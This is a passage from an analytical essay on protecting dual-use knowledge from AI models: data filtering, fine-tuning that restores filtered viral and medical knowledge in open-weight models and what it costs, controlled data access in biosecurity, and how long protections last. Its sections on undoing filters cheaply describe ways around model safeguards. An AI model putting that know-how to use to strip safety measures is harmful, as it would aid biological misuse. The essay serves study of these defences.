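A user can also skip training and put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the documents on dual-use biology. For each abstract, a language model wrote a multiple-choice question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

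*Circuit breaking*, a kind of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from answering even when they were given the abstract. But no model withstood both an abstract and further training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with others because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

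O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the abstract can also read it, so the model adds little. This is obviously true for talvorine, since anyone can read "41 °C" without help. It is less true of a difficult paper, which a model could explain and apply for a reader who wouldn't have understood it. Their test can't settle whether a filtered model could do this, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. A model that lacks background in a subject may well be worse at explaining a hard paper about it, in which case filtering would give some protection even with the paper in the prompt.

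### Larger models lose more

A filter may miss small pieces of information in documents about other topics. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. A travel article might likewise mention that talvorine melts at 41 °C. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the article, including the melting point, or remove all of it.

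Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. In one version of their method, a program replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left the rest of the document unchanged. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise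 concludes, from experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters, that filtering "scales favorably".

The factor of 7,000 measures how little a model learns about medicine without medical text, so it overstates the barrier to a hostile trainer, who will have medical text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. After about 100,000 tokens, the length of a short book, the model predicted new PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. With a token filter, reaching that level took about 230,000 tokens.

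The knowledge probably came back more slowly than these numbers suggest. A short book can't contain much of medicine, so the model may have learned mainly how medical articles are written, and the unfiltered model it was compared with had no extra training on PubMed. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, which is harder and closer to what a publisher cares about. Even so, the contrast between the 7,000-fold figure and one short book shows that much depends on whether the trainer can get the removed text.

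### Viral proteins

The best evidence on how much effort it takes to restore excluded knowledge comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are smaller than the ones behind chatbots, and their developers usually release the parameters.

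Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The two models in each pair differed only in their data, which makes this a cleaner experiment than most.

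Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more with each step up in model size, because the unfiltered models improved quickly and the filtered ones did not keep up. On predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering made no significant difference to the smaller models' performance on this task, perhaps because they had little skill to lose.

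In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had harmed predictions about mutations, and two other families showed almost no harm. The unfiltered model performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce its performance more there. Withholding data therefore gives a publisher little protection where models trained on it would have performed poorly anyway.

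Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had removed. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, to match the unfiltered one at predicting viral proteins, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the skill at predicting mutations cost about $16 to $23 at the same rate. The restored model lost a little of its skill on non-viral proteins, but far less than it regained on viral ones.

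Training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Restoring what the filter had kept out took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, less than 0.5% as much. Someone who downloads a filtered model has to do only this additional training, because the developer has already done the rest.

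### What survived in Evo 2

Researchers made the filtered versions of ESM-2 only for a controlled experiment. Evo 2 is a DNA model that many biologists use, and its developers filtered its training data as a safety measure. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from every domain of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

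In the team's tests, Evo 2 predicted the genomes of these viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in viruses that infect people did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses, the output was close to random. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year by the organisation that led its development, repeats that such output is "effectively random", but adds that more capable future versions will need further safety work.

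In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined whether the gap would last. They built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on an H100, using close relatives of the virus being tested, the model predicted certain excluded viruses as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When the relatives were more distant, the model improved much less, and in one case not significantly.

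Learning to predict the effects of mutations took longer. After about 29 hours on an H100, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained on unfiltered data.

The team also found signs that the model had some relevant knowledge despite the filter. Without training Evo 2 further, they used a small set of laboratory measurements to fit a simple formula to its internal numbers. The formula predicted the effects of mutations with a correlation of 0.159. The viruses were missing from Evo 2's training data, but much of what it learned from other organisms presumably applies to them too.

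This finding may overstate Evo 2's hidden knowledge. Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, and Evo 2's result was only 53% better. Llama's correlation must therefore have been about 0.10, so roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score could come from the measurements used to fit the formula. Evo 2's hidden knowledge accounts for at most the remaining third. Evo 2 beat Llama by a larger margin, 77%, in a similar test of how severe an infection a virus causes, but that test covered only one kind of virus.

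The restored skill would not be of much use to an attacker either. In a plain-language summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. The unfiltered models scored no better, so the same applies to them. These experiments show that people can cheaply undo a filter, but not that the filter was preventing a serious danger in these particular models.

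Another test of Evo 2, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that fine-tuning on excluded viral genomes restored some capabilities to some degree. Maiwald and colleagues note that no such work on Evo 2 can show how much capability there was to restore, because nobody has trained an unfiltered version.

### What it cost to undo a filter

The table compares the experiments. To put the costs on the same basis, it applies Maiwald and colleagues' prices and assumptions to the results of Glarou and Jaggi and of Wei and colleagues. None of the figures includes the cost of finding the data, paying staff or running trials that fail.

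| Filtered model | Missing from its data | Result of further training | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medicine | Predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model | Under 1 cent |
| Text, 6.9 billion (O'Brien and colleagues) | Dual-use biology | Limited recovery, by the team's account | About $50 |
| Proteins, 3 billion (Maiwald and colleagues) | All viruses | Predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | $47–79 |
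| DNA, 7 billion (Wei and colleagues) | Viruses of eukaryotes | Came close to an unfiltered protein model on mutations | About $116 |

The model in the second row is the most resistant. The team tested it on answering questions about dual-use biology, whereas the other models had to predict the next word or the next letter of a protein. Answering the questions requires many separate facts, each of which must appear in the new text. Prediction depends more on general patterns, which a model can learn from a modest sample.

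Talvorine's melting point, like the answers to the biology questions, can't be worked out from general patterns, so a filter can keep it out of a model completely. But a trainer who has the paper needs to restore only that one fact.

In each of these experiments, the filter worked as long as the model had no access to the missing data. The teams then restored the skill with the same kind of data that the filter had removed. For viral proteins, most of that data is in public databases, which is why Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding it in their estimate. A published paper is similarly accessible because its publisher wants people to read it, and anyone who can read it can also put it back into a model.

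### Making a model worse than ignorant

False information might be harder to replace than missing information, so a publisher could perhaps do better by teaching a model something false, as Nightshade tries to do with image generators. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text. They had a language model write two false versions of the documents on dual-use biology, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes, and mixed them into the last stage of training.

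The false documents seemed to slow later fine-tuning slightly, but the team found no compelling evidence that they improved on filtering. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The team also thinks the documents were too inconsistent with one another to implant a coherent belief, so a more careful attempt might work better.

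Glarou and Jaggi had more success by suppressing medical knowledge throughout training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of PubMed articles to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. This advantage over filtering was threefold in their smallest model and grew with model size.

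Only the trainer can do this, because it changes how the model learns rather than what the publisher releases. It is also less of an obstacle than a factor of 20 suggests. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, the computing cost would rise from a fraction of a cent to about four cents, and 2.1 million tokens is the length of a few hundred research papers. The result matters more as a sign that cooperative developers could build stronger protection than filtering gives.

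### Whom a filter stops

Defenders of filtering can point out that the expensive models are much larger than these. Restoring the protein models cost about $1 at 150 million parameters, about $14 at 650 million and $47 to $79 at 3 billion. Larger models improved more with each training step, but they had a larger gap to close and needed more data overall. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

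How much of an obstacle this is depends on how the cost grows with model size. If it rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which many small groups could afford. If it rose with the square of size, restoring the same model would cost around half a million dollars or more. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. But that is a single comparison, and the team trained each model only once, so any forecast for a model a hundred times larger is little better than a guess.

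The evidence from text models is less favorable to defenders. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to undo a filter fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at 1 billion. The computation needed still rose about sevenfold, because a larger model takes more computation to process each token. So an attacker may need more money to undo the filter in a larger model, but not more data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be scarce.

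The skill needed to restore a filtered model is a better argument for filtering. Many people who might misuse a model have never trained one, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some could not do it at present. Keeping a finding out of models mainly protects against these people, but they need less skill than they used to. The research organisation GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models helping people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them. One skilled person can also restore a model and share it for everyone else to download.

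Filtering protects better when the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because users can't train it as they like and the developer can watch what they ask. Users can still paste in a paper, but they need to know which one to look for. Someone who asks such a model what would spoil a shipment of medicine won't learn about talvorine by accident. A publisher gets this benefit only from developers who agree to filter.

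The protein experiments also suggest that withholding data that has not yet been released can help. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models mostly lost skill on those families and kept it on the others. The models did not readily make up for a missing family by learning from the rest. However, Wei and colleagues found that close relatives of an excluded virus were an adequate substitute. Where no close substitute is public, a trainer with $79 and a filtered model has no suitable data to train it on. That favours controlling who can get new data over altering data that everyone can download.

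## Withheld details and controlled access in biology

A publisher that doubts an alteration will keep working can leave the sensitive details out, or share them only with people it has vetted. Outsiders then have no file to train on, however good their models become. Biologists tried this before anyone worried about what AI models might learn, and neither of the two best-known attempts went as intended.

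### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, with 454 deaths. The number had stayed low because the virus did not pass reliably from person to person. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version contagious in ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached much the same result with a different experiment. The journals *Science* and *Nature* were going to publish the two studies.

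That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended leaving out the experimental details. The board feared a bioterror attack, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. It also feared that the details would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely even if every reader were honest.

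The board could only advise. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with the recommendation, and that the journals held the papers back. The Dutch government also tried to use export controls.

In March 2012, the board met again to review revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. NIH explained that the board had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, and had concluded that the findings were directly applicable to work already under way.

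*Science* published Fouchier's paper that June in a free-to-read issue devoted to H5N1, according to the blog emptywheel (2012). The details had stayed out of print for about six months after the board's advice, then became available to everyone at once. The blog called the board's fears "entirely unfounded", but nobody could have known that so soon.

Lewis and colleagues consider the argument over withholding the details largely unresolved. The details would have helped someone who wanted to make a dangerous flu strain, but they would also have helped health officials, who need to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Keeping the details secret therefore makes it harder to guard against dangerous strains that arise naturally.

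The board also gave its advice too late, after the laboratories had done the experiments and Fouchier had announced his result. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public fight over whether to release something draws attention to it and lets attackers learn which approaches experts find most alarming. They recommend considering the hazard before the work begins.

### A toxin that was less new than it looked

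In 2013, researchers identified what they took to be an eighth type of botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison. They reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. This time the researchers themselves asked to publish their findings without putting the toxin's gene sequence in a public database, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed because nobody had an antitoxin.

The lack of an antitoxin was also a good reason to share the sequence. As Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding it severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received the bacterium that makes the toxin and found that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two known types and an existing antitoxin worked against it. They published this in 2016, about three years after the toxin's discovery.

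So the secrecy had rested on a mistake and had made that mistake harder for others to find. Outside laboratories had to use their own samples to correct it. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote added that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Even if nobody had such motives here, whoever keeps a sequence secret faces less competition in studying it.

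In both cases, the choice was close to all or nothing. Lewis and colleagues suggest looking for options in between, such as checking who is asking for the information or writing in jargon that only specialists understand. Checking readers looks like the better option now that a language model can explain the jargon to anyone.

### Five levels for biological data

The older cases were about people reading a paper. More recent proposals concern datasets, because a model trained on biological data may pick up a skill that no single paper describes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from the data. The table simplifies this scheme.

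| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
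| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, most researchers would never hold a copy of the data. They would send their program to a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where it runs without open access to the internet. Only results that have passed a check can leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, because its parameters would contain what it had learned. Health researchers in England already use OpenSAFELY to study patient records this way, but nobody has used such systems for large-scale AI training.

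This is a much stronger protection than a perturbation, and it also blocks the prompt route, at least for outsiders. But it can work only for information that isn't already public, so the scheme covers only newly created data. The vast majority of that data would fall under level 0, and the rules would lapse for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The deadline and right of appeal respond to problems with the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to answer a request, and a scientist who thinks a refusal is arbitrary has little chance of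 overturning it.

The scheme assumes that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how well a variant evades antibodies, to predict those traits well. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, since some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the levels will need revision if that approach improves enough. Level 1 looks weakest because trainers can already restore a filtered skill cheaply from public viral sequences. Levels 3 and 4 are more promising because the measurements take money and expertise to produce, and a trainer can't get them by downloading a better model.

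### Supporters, doubters and Washington

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstates this support when it reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework itself. The abstract of the version in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes "an entreaty", which researchers could sign without agreeing on details such as the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

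Some supporters of controls think they would also benefit science. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data is held in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access as part of a better system. Bloomfield and colleagues expect their levels to encourage common formats, and argue that developers could release models more freely if attackers lacked the data to fine-tune them.

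*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal but raises the most pointed doubt about it: how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The exemption for outbreaks is meant to deal with this, but somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and scientists need the data most while that is still unclear. A few days' delay would have mattered far more in January 2020 than in an ordinary year.

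*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same blog, describes a framework from the security organisation NTI that instead restricts access to biological AI tools according to their risk. This would cover tools whose training data is already public, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the US National Academies prefer to tie responses to specific developments rather than impose blanket restrictions because of hypothetical risks. Waiting has a particular drawback for data, because anyone may have a copy of a dataset by the time a model shows that it was dangerous.

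US policy currently favours openness. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the rules on dual-use biology apply only to institutions that take government money. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. Jassi Pannu, who helped develop the proposal, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so developers who want to be careful have to guess. The Pathogen Data Board would need an act of Congress, though Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could start with rules for its own grantees.

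### A tiered release

Publishers can restrict access to hazardous details without waiting for Congress. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software sometimes missed them. The team had worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing. Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers based on how hazardous they are. Applicants must explain who they are and why they need the material, and sign an agreement on how they will use it.

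The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for a successor if IBBIS can't continue. Under a similar arrangement, a qualified laboratory could have requested the botulinum sequence in 2014 and might have found the working antitoxin sooner, without the sequence becoming public.

### A weakness without a name

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same choice with the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography. They first consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. In their statement of December 5, 2026, they said that the flaws are mathematical and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery. A date might help a rival guess which model made the discovery, and so how much computing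 it took.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had kept the matter secret for months before that, discussing it privately since the summer. Officials asked the companies to pause the work, partly because they feared China might steal it, but it is unclear whether all the companies did. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

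In the same week, Anthropic published another result in full, a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, notes that this attack would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions", so nobody can use it yet. Publishing it while withholding the result that somebody might use was sensible, and close to Lewis and colleagues' recommendation to disclose in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

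The public had trouble telling the two findings apart. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting systems in use, without saying whether it meant Anthropic's paper. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the NSA's warning was not about Anthropic's paper, and that the other discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms either.

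People filled in the missing details with speculation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes speculation that the most widely used methods were completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks left. Bitcoin plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that a US official felt the need to say that nobody had to hoard food. The joint statement was partly meant to calm the alarm, so the companies' initial lack of detail led them to disclose more.

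Still, withholding suits this case better than it suited the toxin. Researchers had to study the secret itself to develop an antitoxin, but a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its old system. The secrecy also has a natural end, though it comes later than the companies' own 2027 deadline, since Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch. Encrypted files that someone has already copied will stay exposed after that.

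### The price of secrecy

The hint is the one drawback that a publisher can't avoid by choosing readers carefully. Anyone who followed the news in December 2026 learned that some cryptography in current use has a mathematical flaw, that AI can find it, and that two companies found it separately. A rival can infer that the search is worth paying for. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of criminals, so the hint mainly helps states, which might well have looked anyway.

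A warning can even create the interest it was meant to prevent. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme.

A publisher can sometimes withhold a detail and leave only a very small hint. The talvorine laboratory could print "store below 25 °C" and leave out the melting point. Pharmacists would lose almost nothing they need, and a model trained on the paper could not learn the figure from it. A saboteur would learn only that heat is worth trying, which is true of many medicines. But both the saboteur and a chemist who wanted to improve the tablets would have to ask for the number or measure it again.

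The risk of a leak depends on how many people have the details. Suppose that each approved reader has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. The chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is

$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% a year with 20 readers and 63% with 1,000. One leak is enough because it releases a clean copy. A publisher who wants to be fair to researchers therefore has to accept more risk, unless the readers work in an environment that never gives them the file. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose hidden watermarks to trace a leak to its source. These might deter an insider, but they can't bring the data back, and it is still difficult to make them survive edits to the data.

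Small risks of this kind are a reason to keep the list of readers short, but a short list is usually unfair. Britain's agency learned of the cryptographic discovery through classified channels, while most organisations using the same algorithms heard about it from the news. In December 2011, the World Health Organization expressed concern that the bird flu research could undermine a new international agreement on pandemic preparedness, according to the list in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013). Under that agreement, countries share virus samples and expect to share in the benefits. A country that can't read what foreign laboratories learned from its samples has little reason to send more.

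Secure research environments could widen or narrow access, depending on how they are funded. They are expensive, especially with enough computing power to train AI models, so a small laboratory could not build its own. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, partly supported by usage fees. Without that funding, the rules would favour rich institutions.

The slowdown in research is harder to measure, because nobody can count the treatments that people would otherwise have developed. The toxin case suggests the slowdown can be serious, and so does a 2001 paper about a modified mousepox virus. Critics thought it showed how someone might make smallpox resist vaccines, but its publication also prompted work on drugs against smallpox that withholding the paper might have delayed.

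### The case for open science

Goldwasser accepts that discoverers should handle a dangerous finding carefully, particularly when others need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in defence of their own research.

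Her distinction is less clear than it sounds. Open scrutiny requires access to the details, and for now outside cryptographers can't check the weaknesses or look for related ones. If they have to wait until 2030, research on those algorithms will have slowed, even if nobody intended that. The best reply is that the secrecy should be as narrow and brief as possible, and that some independent experts should see the details from the start, because a secret that only its discoverers have checked could turn out like the toxin.

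A second objection is that determined adversaries will find the information anyway. This is persuasive for cryptography, where the likely adversaries are states and anyone who rediscovers a mathematical idea has all of it. It is weaker for data on viruses, because reproducing a large set of laboratory measurements means making every one, which requires equipment and training and involves some personal danger.

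Lewis and colleagues also mention the concern that censorship drives worrying research underground, where nobody can respond to it. Controlled access addresses this better than a ban, since researchers who can apply for data have less reason to hide their work. This works only if applications succeed within a reasonable time. Scientists have complained that NIH's committees seemed to use privacy controls to block disfavoured research, and a board with power over pathogen data could do the same. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore let researchers appeal to a body that neither funds them nor rejected their application.

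## Why a protection must outlast every later model

Controlled access keeps the file itself away from outsiders. A publisher who puts an altered file on the open web gives the trainer both the file and the next move. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worked out what follows from this for photographs of faces, but their argument applies to any released file. It has four premises:

1. Copies of the file persist.
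2. The publisher cannot change those copies.
3. Training methods improve.
4. One success is enough, because others can copy its result.

If all four are true, a protection has to be *forward-compatible*, meaning it must work against every model anyone later applies to the file, for as long as the contents could do harm.

### Copies and later models

In June 2019, Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs for training face recognisers, from its website. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) notes that a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned-up version. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), people also kept downloading the original from a file-sharing site. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of MS-Celeb-1M and two other image collections, which researchers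 used hundreds of times in published papers after their withdrawal. MagFace, one of the extractors that Fawkes 1.0 failed to fool, was trained on MS-Celeb-1M and appeared almost two years after Microsoft took the collection down.

Use of a withdrawn file declines over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that earlier researchers had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M, while a search in December 2022 found only four. But a GitHub search misses private copies, and a publisher needs every copy to disappear. Scientific papers are even harder to recall than photographs because libraries and archives keep them on purpose.

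A publisher clearly cannot change a copy that someone else has stored. A journal can replace the talvorine paper on its own site with a better-protected version, which helps against trainers who have not yet downloaded it, but even they may find the old version in an archive.

Training methods are clearly improving, but improvements don't necessarily weaken every protection. Image recognisers from 2019 did worse on old perturbations than those from 2018, and on one exam TextCloak harmed a 14-billion-parameter model more than a smaller related model. Improvements are most likely to weaken a protection that relies on a difference between how models and people read. Developers are trying to remove such differences for their own reasons, and their work helps even a trainer who has never heard of the protection.

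Most trainers will never try to defeat a protection. This is a reasonable objection to requiring that it outlast every later model, because most people get their answers from a few popular chatbots. If a hostile group extracts the melting point from a protected paper and keeps its model private, other chatbots still can't provide it. One successful attack is enough only if its results spread, for example because someone posts the melting point, shares the model or publishes the cleaning method. Posting the melting point takes a single sentence. Developers of popular chatbots may also defeat the protection unintentionally, since many of them now rewrite web text before training on it.

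### Ten years at 80%

Suppose a protection has an 80% chance of surviving each year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance that it survives *t* years is

$$S(t) = 0.8^{\,t}$$

This gives 51% after three years, 33% after five and 11% after ten. The 80% is an assumption, and results from real tools suggest it is too high. The original Fawkes failed against Microsoft's new recognition model within half a year of its release.

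The calculation treats all trainers as one opponent. If *n* trainers work independently, and each has a 20% chance of defeating the protection in any year, the chance that it survives all of them for *t* years falls to 0.8 raised to the power *nt*.

| Independent trainers | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% | 0.001% |

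Real trainers are not independent. They read the same research and start from the same downloadable models, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, five trainers would be no more of a threat to a protection than one. With three trainers, a protection's chance of lasting ten years is therefore between 0.1% and 11%, which is low even at the top of the range.

The figure of 11% also assumes that all protections are equally fragile. Suppose instead that half are sound and never fail, while the other half have a 60% chance of surviving each year. The average survival rate in the first year is still 80%, but about half survive ten years. So the argument doesn't prove that every protection will fail. But publishers have to choose on the day of release, when a sound protection and a fragile one look alike.

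### What a delay is worth

A protection that fails after three years may still be enough if a countermeasure is ready by then. Suppose the laboratory could either protect talvorine shipments with insulated boxes, which take two years to introduce, or develop a tablet that melts at a higher temperature, which takes ten years because of trials and approvals. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of sabotage in each year when models can provide the melting point and the countermeasure isn't ready.

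| Countermeasure | Years exposed without protection | Years exposed with a three-year delay | Chance of sabotage without protection | Chance of sabotage with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated boxes (2 years) | 2 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| New tablet (10 years) | 10 | 7 | 40% | 30% |

The same delay removes the whole risk in one case and a quarter of it in the other. An uncertain delay is worth less. A protection with an 80% chance of surviving each year has a 64% chance of lasting the two years until the boxes are ready.

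The delay helps only if somebody starts on the countermeasure at once. Altering a paper has an advantage over withholding it, because everyone who might design a better box can read the paper on the first day. But the laboratory gains nothing if the protection makes it feel safe enough to put off the boxes for three years.

Some information also becomes harmless over time. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a study of internet encryption, estimates how long different kinds of data must stay secret. Payment card data must stay secret for about 5 to 10 years and health records for 25 to 50 or more, while US rules for declassifying national security information set periods of 25, 50 and 75 years. A protection with an 80% chance of surviving each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting 5 years and a 0.4%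 chance of lasting 25. For a 90% chance of lasting 25 years, its risk of failure could be no more than about 0.4% a year.

Dual-use findings vary widely in how long they matter. A flaw in a program stops mattering once everyone has installed the fix. Talvorine's melting point matters for as long as pharmacies stock the tablets, and a finding about the human body may matter for as long as there are people.

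A publisher can at least put newer protections on newer papers. Suppose the laboratory publishes one paper a year, always with the latest tool, and each paper's protection has an 80% chance of surviving each year. After ten years, between three and four of the ten papers are still protected, on average. After thirty years, about four of the thirty are. The number of protected papers levels off at four while the number of exposed ones keeps growing. This approach suits a laboratory whose old results quickly become obsolete, because the protected papers are mostly the recent ones.

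### A face and a fact

A company that wants to recognise Mara needs a picture of her. Many people may have one, but most of them have met her or photographed her, and she can ask some of them to take their pictures down. A description of her face in words is not much use to a face-recognition system.

A fact can spread without the text that first reported it. Once the laboratory has reported that talvorine melts at 41 °C, a review article may list the figure in a table, a speaker may put it on a slide, and a newspaper may mention it in a story about spoiled medicine. Each restatement lacks any protection the laboratory added to its own paper, because the laboratory had no control over the new wording. If 20 later papers cite the original and each independently has a one in ten chance of repeating the number, the chance that at least one repeats it is 88%.

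Restatement also provides the repetition that models usually need to learn a fact in pretraining. More useful facts are restated more often, so they are easier to learn and therefore harder to protect.

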